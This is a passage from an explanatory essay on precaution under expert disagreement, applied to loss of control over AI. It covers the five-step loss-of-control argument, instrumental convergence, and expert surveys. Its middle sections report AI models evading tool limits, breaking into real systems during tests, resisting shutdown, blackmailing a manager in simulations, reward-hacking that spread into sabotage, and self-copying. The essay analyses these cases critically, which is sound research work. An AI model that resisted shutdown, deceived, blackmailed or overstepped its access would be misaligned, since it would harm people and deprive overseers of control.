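Peterson's version of precaution excludes negligible chances, and comparing expected costs may seem to need a similar limit. Suppose the harm in the example were a million instead of 1,000. A credence of one in 10,000 would then easily justify the restriction, because the restriction would prevent an expected harm of 70 at a cost of 20. If the harm were a billion, a credence of one in ten million would be enough. Without a limit, anyone could justify almost any measure by describing a large enough disaster.

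Some agencies therefore disregard probabilities below a fixed cut-off, a practice known as *de minimis*. This saves time and stops far-fetched fears from crowding out serious ones. But the result depends on how the regulator divides up the risks. Suppose the cut-off is one in a thousand, and a hundred chemicals each have an independent one in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster. The regulator would ignore all of them, even though there is a nearly 5 percent chance that at least one will cause a disaster. Peterson's rule goes wrong in the same way in the case of the repair method with five possible faults.

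A probability cut-off is especially unreliable for a disputed mechanism, because experts can estimate very small probabilities only roughly. It makes more sense to ask what each estimate is based on. One expert may give a mechanism a 0.5 percent chance after seeing two of its four steps occur in a laboratory, while another gives the same figure because nothing can be ruled out. The regulator has much more reason to rely on the first estimate.

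Less costly measures should also require less evidence. In the example, a restriction costing 2 instead of 20 would be worthwhile at a credence of about 0.3 percent. A brief voluntary pause, like the one biologists observed in 1974, therefore needs much less evidence than a permanent ban.

### How often has precaution been a false alarm?

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this claim by collecting the critics' own examples. Hansen and Tickner's chapter lists all 88. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not as suspected. The reviewers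 relied on international scientific assessments where these existed, then on national ones, and otherwise on the research literature.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
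| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, the slow approval of irradiated food in the United States, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin case clearly involved a dispute about mechanism. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. They add that the costs were mostly economic, and lower where people had alternatives. Steel also examined alleged cases of excessive precaution and found that many led to no regulation and most of the rest led only to limited measures that were fairly easy to reverse.

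Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the reviewers called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and statistical associations as proven causes, and that they counted the lack of a known safe dose as evidence of danger. The criticism is serious because a cautious default assumption can't show that caution was justified. The Scientific Alliance, a campaign group hostile to the precautionary principle, complained in an article on Cambridge Network that "high confidence" was the reviewers' own subjective judgement. It also wrongly accused them of treating the link between the MMR vaccine and autism as an open question. The reviewers had listed it as an alarm that led to no regulation, and said that large studies had found no link.

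Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Even if every verdict is right, four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't measure how often precaution fails, because the cases came from critics' books and articles rather than a representative sample of regulations, and in some of them nobody regulated anything. Of the 32 cases judged to be either a real risk or a false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm. The undecided cases could raise that proportion a great deal.

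A low rate of false alarms would not show that regulators had struck the right balance either. In the worked example, restricting permanently at a credence of 4 percent is better than doing nothing, yet 24 out of 25 such restrictions would be unnecessary. A regulator who acted on many independent threats like this would raise many false alarms and still have decided well. If real regulators raise very few, they may be waiting for much stronger evidence than the stakes justify. Hansen and Tickner suspect that they are, because agencies expect lawsuits and accusations of hysteria when they act too soon.

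## What exactly do experts dispute about loss of control over AI?

Several rules for making decisions when experts disagree depend on whether a plausible mechanism leads to the harm. For advanced AI, the most serious feared harm is a loss of control that people might be unable to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, says that some researchers think this could end in human extinction. Others think such outcomes are implausible because they believe that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that people will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it.

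The usual argument has five steps, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Step | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems pursue goals over long tasks | Observed in ordinary use |
| 2. Training gives some of them goals that their developers did not intend | Unintended behaviour observed; lasting goals inferred |
| 3. Those goals give them reason to resist correction | Resistance observed in laboratories; the reason for it inferred |
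| 4. They become able to defeat correction | Inferred from improving skills |
| 5. People cannot regain control | No experiment has reached this step |

Two experts who reject the conclusion may therefore disagree with each other. One may think that trained systems have no goals of their own, while the other accepts that they do but thinks people could always cut the power. Surveys that collect only an overall probability don't show this disagreement, and they can also make two people look further apart than they are. If a believer gives each step a probability of 80 percent, assuming that the earlier steps hold, and a sceptic gives each 50 percent, the believer's overall figure is 33 percent and the sceptic's is 3 percent, although they differ only moderately on any one step.

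### Long tasks

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) still lost track of long tasks at the end of 2025 and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) put the doubling time for certain software tasks at four to seven months. By late 2026, leading systems often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

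So if a "goal" is just an outcome that the system keeps working towards when its first attempts fail, there is little left to dispute about step 1. It is unclear whether any goal outlasts the task. A system that spends three days rewriting a program may have no goal left once it delivers the result. Loss of control seems to require either a goal that outlasts the task or a single, very long task that gives the system a great deal of access.

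### Goals that nobody chose

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern AI model. They reward behaviour they like, and several different goals may produce the same behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the reward poorly measures what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing people that it was right, but did not make its answers more accurate. In other cases the reward matches what the developers want, but the model learns a different goal. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether it had learned to collect the coin or to go to that spot.

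Large language models may be less prone to this mistake than a small game-playing agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites evidence that these models learn general concepts, such as theft, and apply them fairly reliably to new cases.

But a model can also generalise in a bad direction. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of an experimental model that learned to cheat on real coding exercises. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. The researchers had given it information about ways to cheat, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour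 did not appear. The model seems to have learned from what cheating *means*, as Thorstad would expect, and to have behaved worse as a result.

### Unintended actions on real systems

In 2026, unintended behaviour also affected outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a local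 police department a tip about a homicide that included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Four earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In one incident, according to Fortune (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so it was online.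 At one point the model had reasoned that it was still in a simulation.

The tests themselves explain much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. The developers told the models to attack something and gave them false information about what it was. But Fortune reports that in one incident the model kept attacking after it had apparent evidence that its target was real. And when Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of harming someone.

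A separate test avoids part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in Anthropic's public models, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its other tests and training and found no further incident as serious as its four. This result is reassuring about how often such incidents had happened, but less so about what a model will do when it has a difficult task and real access.

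None of these incidents shows a model pursuing a lasting goal of its own. Anthropic found that in the four break-ins the models never strayed from the exercise, sometimes tried to stop it, and did not hide what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the details fit the simpler explanation that the models pursued an assigned goal with too little regard for its limits. Such behaviour is still unintended and can do damage, but it supports only the weaker version of step 2.

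### Why would a machine resist correction?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system would protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers took care to prevent this. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same sub-goals. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to run a warehouse would both achieve more by staying switched on, even if neither feared death or disliked people.

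Alexander Turner and colleagues made part of this argument precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between the states of a small artificial world and collects a reward in each. If someone switches the agent off, it stays in one state for ever, whereas staying on keeps many other states within reach. In a simplified version, suppose the agent can reach *n* different lasting outcomes if it stays on. For every set of rewards that makes "off" the best outcome, swapping the rewards around produces *n* other sets that make something else best. If all these sets are equally likely, then

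$$P(\text{the best plan avoids shutdown}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine outcomes, the probability is 90 percent.

The mathematics is sound, but developers do not choose rewards at random, and a trained system need not follow the best possible plan for any reward. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár came closer to real training by counting only the rewards that fit what a system had learned. They still treated those rewards as equally likely in situations the training had not covered, which Thorstad thinks is plainly wrong. Suppose a system that has learned not to steal comes across someone's unattended albino snake. On Krakovna and Kramár's assumption, the chance that it leaves the snake alone falls with every additional thing it could do with the snake, whereas real systems, like people, carry over what they have learned about stealing.

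In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random. He finds that a rational agent would then lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open. He finds no such tendency towards the other sub-goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument supports a prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. But a switched-off agent has no options, so his result still seems to give step 3 some support.

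Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on could serve one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals, so an agent that understood what it was about to cause might have good reason to stop. This is a strong reply to anyone who derives disaster from instrumental convergence alone. But it works only if the system cares about something the catastrophe would destroy, which step 2 puts in doubt. Thorstad discusses only catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A regulator would also want to be able to switch off a system doing lesser harm, such as emptying bank accounts, and far fewer goals would give that system a reason to stop.

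The same question about caring arises with a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. He proved that, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, the agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen while the button stays unpressed. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked. He argues that a shutdown request is evidence that a person sees some danger, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will also treat the request itself as a reason to shut down. Thornley's defenders would have to show that future systems will be badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

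Guarding against step 3 also has a downside if the step is false. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid with no preference between longer and shorter runs. This removes one motive for resisting shutdown. But Thorstad points out that such an agent will also pass up many chances to collect more coins by running longer, no matter how many coins are available.

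### Shutdown tests and blackmail tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) carried out what Thorstad describes as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

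Unclear instructions explain much of this resistance. The researchers had given the models a task without telling them that shutting down mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted the task lowered its rate to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers wrote that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

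A team at Google DeepMind repeated the test on three leading models with clearer wording. Resistance disappeared when the team explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when the team gave a reason for the shutdown, which was that it would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. This counts against self-preservation as the cause of the original result, because a system trying to preserve itself should have resisted more on hearing that. The experiments show that some models keep working after a shutdown warning, and that one of them did so against direct instructions, but they give little reason to think that instrumental convergence was the cause.

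The UN panel was less cautious. In its July 2026 report, it states that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but it does not give the design of any experiment or how often this happened. It also mentions models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" and cites a 2024 survey that predates the tests described here. The panel is not a fully independent check on the *International AI Safety Report*, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and led that report, which the panel cites repeatedly.

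In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but scientists can rarely guarantee that a technology will never do harm, and the WTO's Appellate Body refused to let governments rely on that kind of uncertainty. The panel's more useful finding is that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In a small example of this problem, two reasonably clear instructions to Grok 4 failed most of the time.

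The blackmail tests have attracted more publicity than the shutdown tests. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 worked in a simulated company and read emails suggesting that a manager would soon shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in as many as 96 percent of the scenarios tested, and that models from other companies behaved similarly.

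*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, are hard to interpret. It compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers thought she had combined two words to make a new one. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting his signs without realising it.

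Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on AI. Some of it relies on anecdotes. In a well-known one, GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired online, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model. Other studies define misconduct too loosely. In one, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 percent of its chess games against a strong program. That looks like cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and these may just have been poor moves. The blackmail test closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a model wavers in the same way between conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend.

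Their criticisms of the evidence available in mid-2025 are convincing, and they do not dismiss the danger. They accept that rewards can be poorly specified and that models learn from text full of human plots and deceptions. Anthropic now explains the blackmail similarly. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company attributes the behaviour to online writing that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, and says newer models no longer do it.

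If the model was imitating stories, the blackmail is poor evidence for instrumental convergence, though it would harm a real victim just as much. Developers can train out a habit picked up from fiction, and Anthropic says it has done so, but behaviour that came from correct reasoning about how to achieve a goal would tend to return as models became better at reasoning. A useful experiment would compare models trained with and without such stories and check whether resistance grows with ability in both groups.

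### Could AI systems defeat correction?

Resistance matters little if it always fails. The argument for step 4 is that AI systems are quickly getting better at the relevant skills, especially hacking. The UN panel reports that in 2026 a model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On a standard test of reproducing known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year. However, the *International AI Safety Report* says a system would have to combine several such skills, in the right order, over long periods and against people trying to stop it. It concluded that, at the end of 2025, systems could not do this. They have improved considerably since, but no published test has covered the whole combination.

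Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case against steps 4 and 5 in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but organisations take decades to rebuild their work around them and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and argue that an intelligent system has only the power people give it or fail to withhold. They think a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at many small jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one. People can also use ordinary safeguards such as audits, limited access and automatic cut-offs, which work whatever the system's goals are.

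The usual reply is that a system might earn trust by behaving well only under supervision, and some models have behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a laboratory test. Adoption has also been faster in some places than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity suggests. The UN panel reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code. Software companies can adopt a new tool much faster than hospitals or power stations. If AI companies are the first to hand over important work to AI, slow adoption elsewhere may not help much.

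Both sides can find support in the break-ins of 2026. The models reached the internet because of a human mistake at a company that takes these dangers seriously, so limited access is a less dependable safeguard than it sounds. But as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, nobody permanently lost control of a model, and the company added protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. A plausible crux would be a system that gained access its operators had not granted and kept it after they tried to revoke it. None of the incidents Anthropic described came close to this.

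### Could people recover?

Experts also disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between extremely costly and impossible as critical. A country that had to shut down its data centres for a month would suffer greatly but recover. Someone who thinks such a shutdown is possible but rejects permanent loss of control could be counted in a survey as either a believer or a sceptic, depending on the wording.

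A system would be hardest to stop if it could copy itself to computers that its owners did not control. Anyone trying to remove it would have to find every copy, perhaps in countries that refused to help. People might also depend on the system too much to switch it off. However, AI needs specialised chips, electricity and money, all of which leave traces, and the people trying to stop it would have powerful AI too. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and data to a new server. But the models tested could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers.

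These tests measure the ability to spread, not whether people could stop it. Researchers could learn more from drills in which one team spreads a harmless program across a closed network and another team tries to remove it. As with mirror bacteria, a decisive experiment would mean causing the disaster, so judgements about step 5 will continue to rest mainly on argument.

### Routes that skip steps

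Refuting one step of this argument would not rule out loss of control, which could happen in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, either out of malice or because they believe that AI should be free. Such a system could resist correction because someone had told it to, without an accidental goal or instrumental convergence. Thorstad's and Gallow's objections do not apply to this route, but Narayanan and Kapoor's still do.

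People could also lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI would cause this. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a "passive" form, in which societies rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that human control weakens. Even if every system did what its owner asked and would shut down on request, people might depend on the systems too much to make that request. Tests of shutdown resistance would not detect this dependence.

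## What do surveys of AI experts tell a regulator?

Headline figures from several recent surveys of how seriously experts take loss of control range from 0.12 percent to more than 20 percent. The researchers asked different questions of different groups, which accounts for much of this range.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

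Another group, chosen at random from the same researchers, gave a median probability of 10 percent that human *inability to control* advanced AI will cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a mechanism apparently made the outcome seem more probable. Wording affected the estimates of timing even more. The researchers gave an even chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks.

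In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The team, at University College London (UCL), surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in June and July 2024, asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 percent, and 7 percent of the answers concerned jobs.

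The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry most about unemployment. The 3 percent also excludes worries about "alignment and control", which the team counted separately at 4 percent. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story". Together, the two categories still come to only about 7 percent. The survey is good evidence that few AI researchers worry most about loss of control, but it doesn't show how many think it impossible.

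People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer such surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent when the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a similar question to their audience. Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, but its invitation didn't mention risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 percent. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but this is a good reply to the charge that committed believers produced the result. It doesn't show that the 5 percent is more than a guess.

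### What counts as a catastrophe?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions, and a 12 percent chance with practical and affordable precautions.

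The "dangerous capabilities" figure covers systems that are good at deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from criminals, a system with the wrong goals or a malfunction, so it is not the probability of losing control. For misaligned AI, which is closer to loss of control, the average was about 17 percent. The experts could count more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy as catastrophic, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would qualify even if it killed nobody.

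The average also doesn't show how sharply the experts disagreed. They disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level, and Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement over risks with no past cases to count, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities. All the participants worked on AI risk or governance, and some had nominated themselves, so they may have been more worried than AI researchers in general.

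The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a much higher threshold for catastrophe. Its 339 experts make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026 they were asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

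| Survey | What counts as the harm | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar | 2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (mean) |
| LEAP, large catastrophe | Over a tenth of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
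| LEAP, smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

LEAP's large catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, about 800 times as many deaths as Saeri's definition requires. The LEAP experts gave it a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress, far below the 21.5 percent from Saeri's panel. Much of this gap probably comes from the definitions, because the LEAP experts considered a smaller event, with a threshold of 50 deaths, much more likely. They gave that event a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance of coming by 2031, which together imply about a 16 percent chance by 2031. That estimate is crude because it multiplies medians, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than Saeri's million.

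The choice between LEAP's 2 percent and 10 percent depends on how fast AI is improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. Leading systems already often finish jobs of that length, so the higher figure now deserves more weight than the lower one, although the rapid scenario also requires great progress in robotics. Combining the two figures using the panel's earlier answers about which scenario is likelier would be unwise without checking exactly what the experts were asked to predict. The institute at first misreported those answers, an error described in titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and later corrected its report.

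Both LEAP figures cover more than loss of control. A war fought with autonomous weapons or a pandemic that terrorists started with an AI-designed pathogen could also count as an "AI-related" catastrophe, so an expert who thinks AI will always obey its users could still answer 10 percent.

### Unfamiliar with the argument, or unconvinced by it?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about the mechanism more directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

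Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the danger. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". Respondents who expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe, a view he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". He identified the two views from correlations between answers, some of them weak, so many respondents may have held a mixture of both.

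Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly describes this as the share who had *heard* of it. His results show that 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. Among people familiar with the idea, 29 percent thought future AI would be a mere tool, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that sceptics may often be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises.

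Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (–0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way. People who already fear advanced AI are more likely to study its safety and learn the vocabulary, and fellowships and employers in the field may prefer applicants who share the fear. If so, teaching the term to more experts might change few minds.

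Most of Field's safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

Other evidence counts against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. Field's respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent among those who had barely thought about the subject was no more sceptical than the median respondent overall. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, more than twice as many as knew instrumental convergence well.

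Field's most useful result for a regulator is that safety researchers and academics differed only slightly about whether AI systems would have a reason to resist correction, but a great deal about whether people could overcome the resistance. Both are steps in the five-step argument for loss of control. Safety researchers averaged 3.7 out of 5 and academics 3.4 on whether self-preservation and control drives will emerge. Safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. A sample of seven safety researchers is too small to establish this, but the pattern is worth testing in a larger survey, because doubts about the two steps call for different research.

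### Twenty-two people look for a crux

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change people's minds about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried group were all specialists in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists.

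The participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The catastrophe could be extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

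These figures don't show how expert opinion as a whole divides, because the organisers chose people who disagreed and found the worried participants through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism movement. But the exercise does test whether sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. These sceptics remained unconvinced after spending two weeks' working time on them, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

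The participants then looked for cruxes, in the form of questions that time would answer by 2030. For each question, a participant gave the probability $q$ that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. To be consistent, these had to average out to the participant's present estimate:

$$P = q\,P_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{no}}$$

A question matters to someone if $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$ are far apart and neither answer is almost certain. The organisers used these numbers to calculate how much an answer would be expected to change each person's view, and how much it would narrow the gap between a worried person's view and a sceptic's.

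The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent, so most of the disagreement concerned things that nobody expected to learn by 2030.

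The figure is small partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. Suppose both sides agree that some discovery is ten times likelier if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the discovery should raise a worried person's estimate of catastrophe from 20 percent to 71 percent, and a sceptic's from 0.12 percent to 1.2 percent. The gap grows from 20 points to 70 even though both sides interpret the evidence the same way. A regulator should therefore also look at how much a discovery would change each side's odds, because a tenfold increase in a sceptic's estimate could justify a cheap precaution.

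Four disagreements remained at the end:

- how long it will take before AI far surpasses people at everything that matters;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced system;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

All but the first correspond roughly to steps in the argument for loss of control. These disagreements reflected a more general difference in how the two groups reasoned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

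The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many of the sceptics therefore thought that AI could do enormous harm, but doubted that it would end humanity this century.

It isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration to leave most minds unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and the rest gave more complicated answers.

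Track records do not yet show which side to trust either. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which counts against the sceptics' expectation of slow progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that across all 38 questions answered so far, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. A forecaster who correctly predicts rapid progress in AI may still be wrong about whether people will control it.

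### A questionnaire that follows the chain

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the root disagreements in arguments about existential risk from AI by type. About 40 percent were about cause and effect, 26 percent were about forecasts and only 11 percent were about value judgements. A survey that asks only how likely the outcome is will therefore miss the most common source of disagreement.

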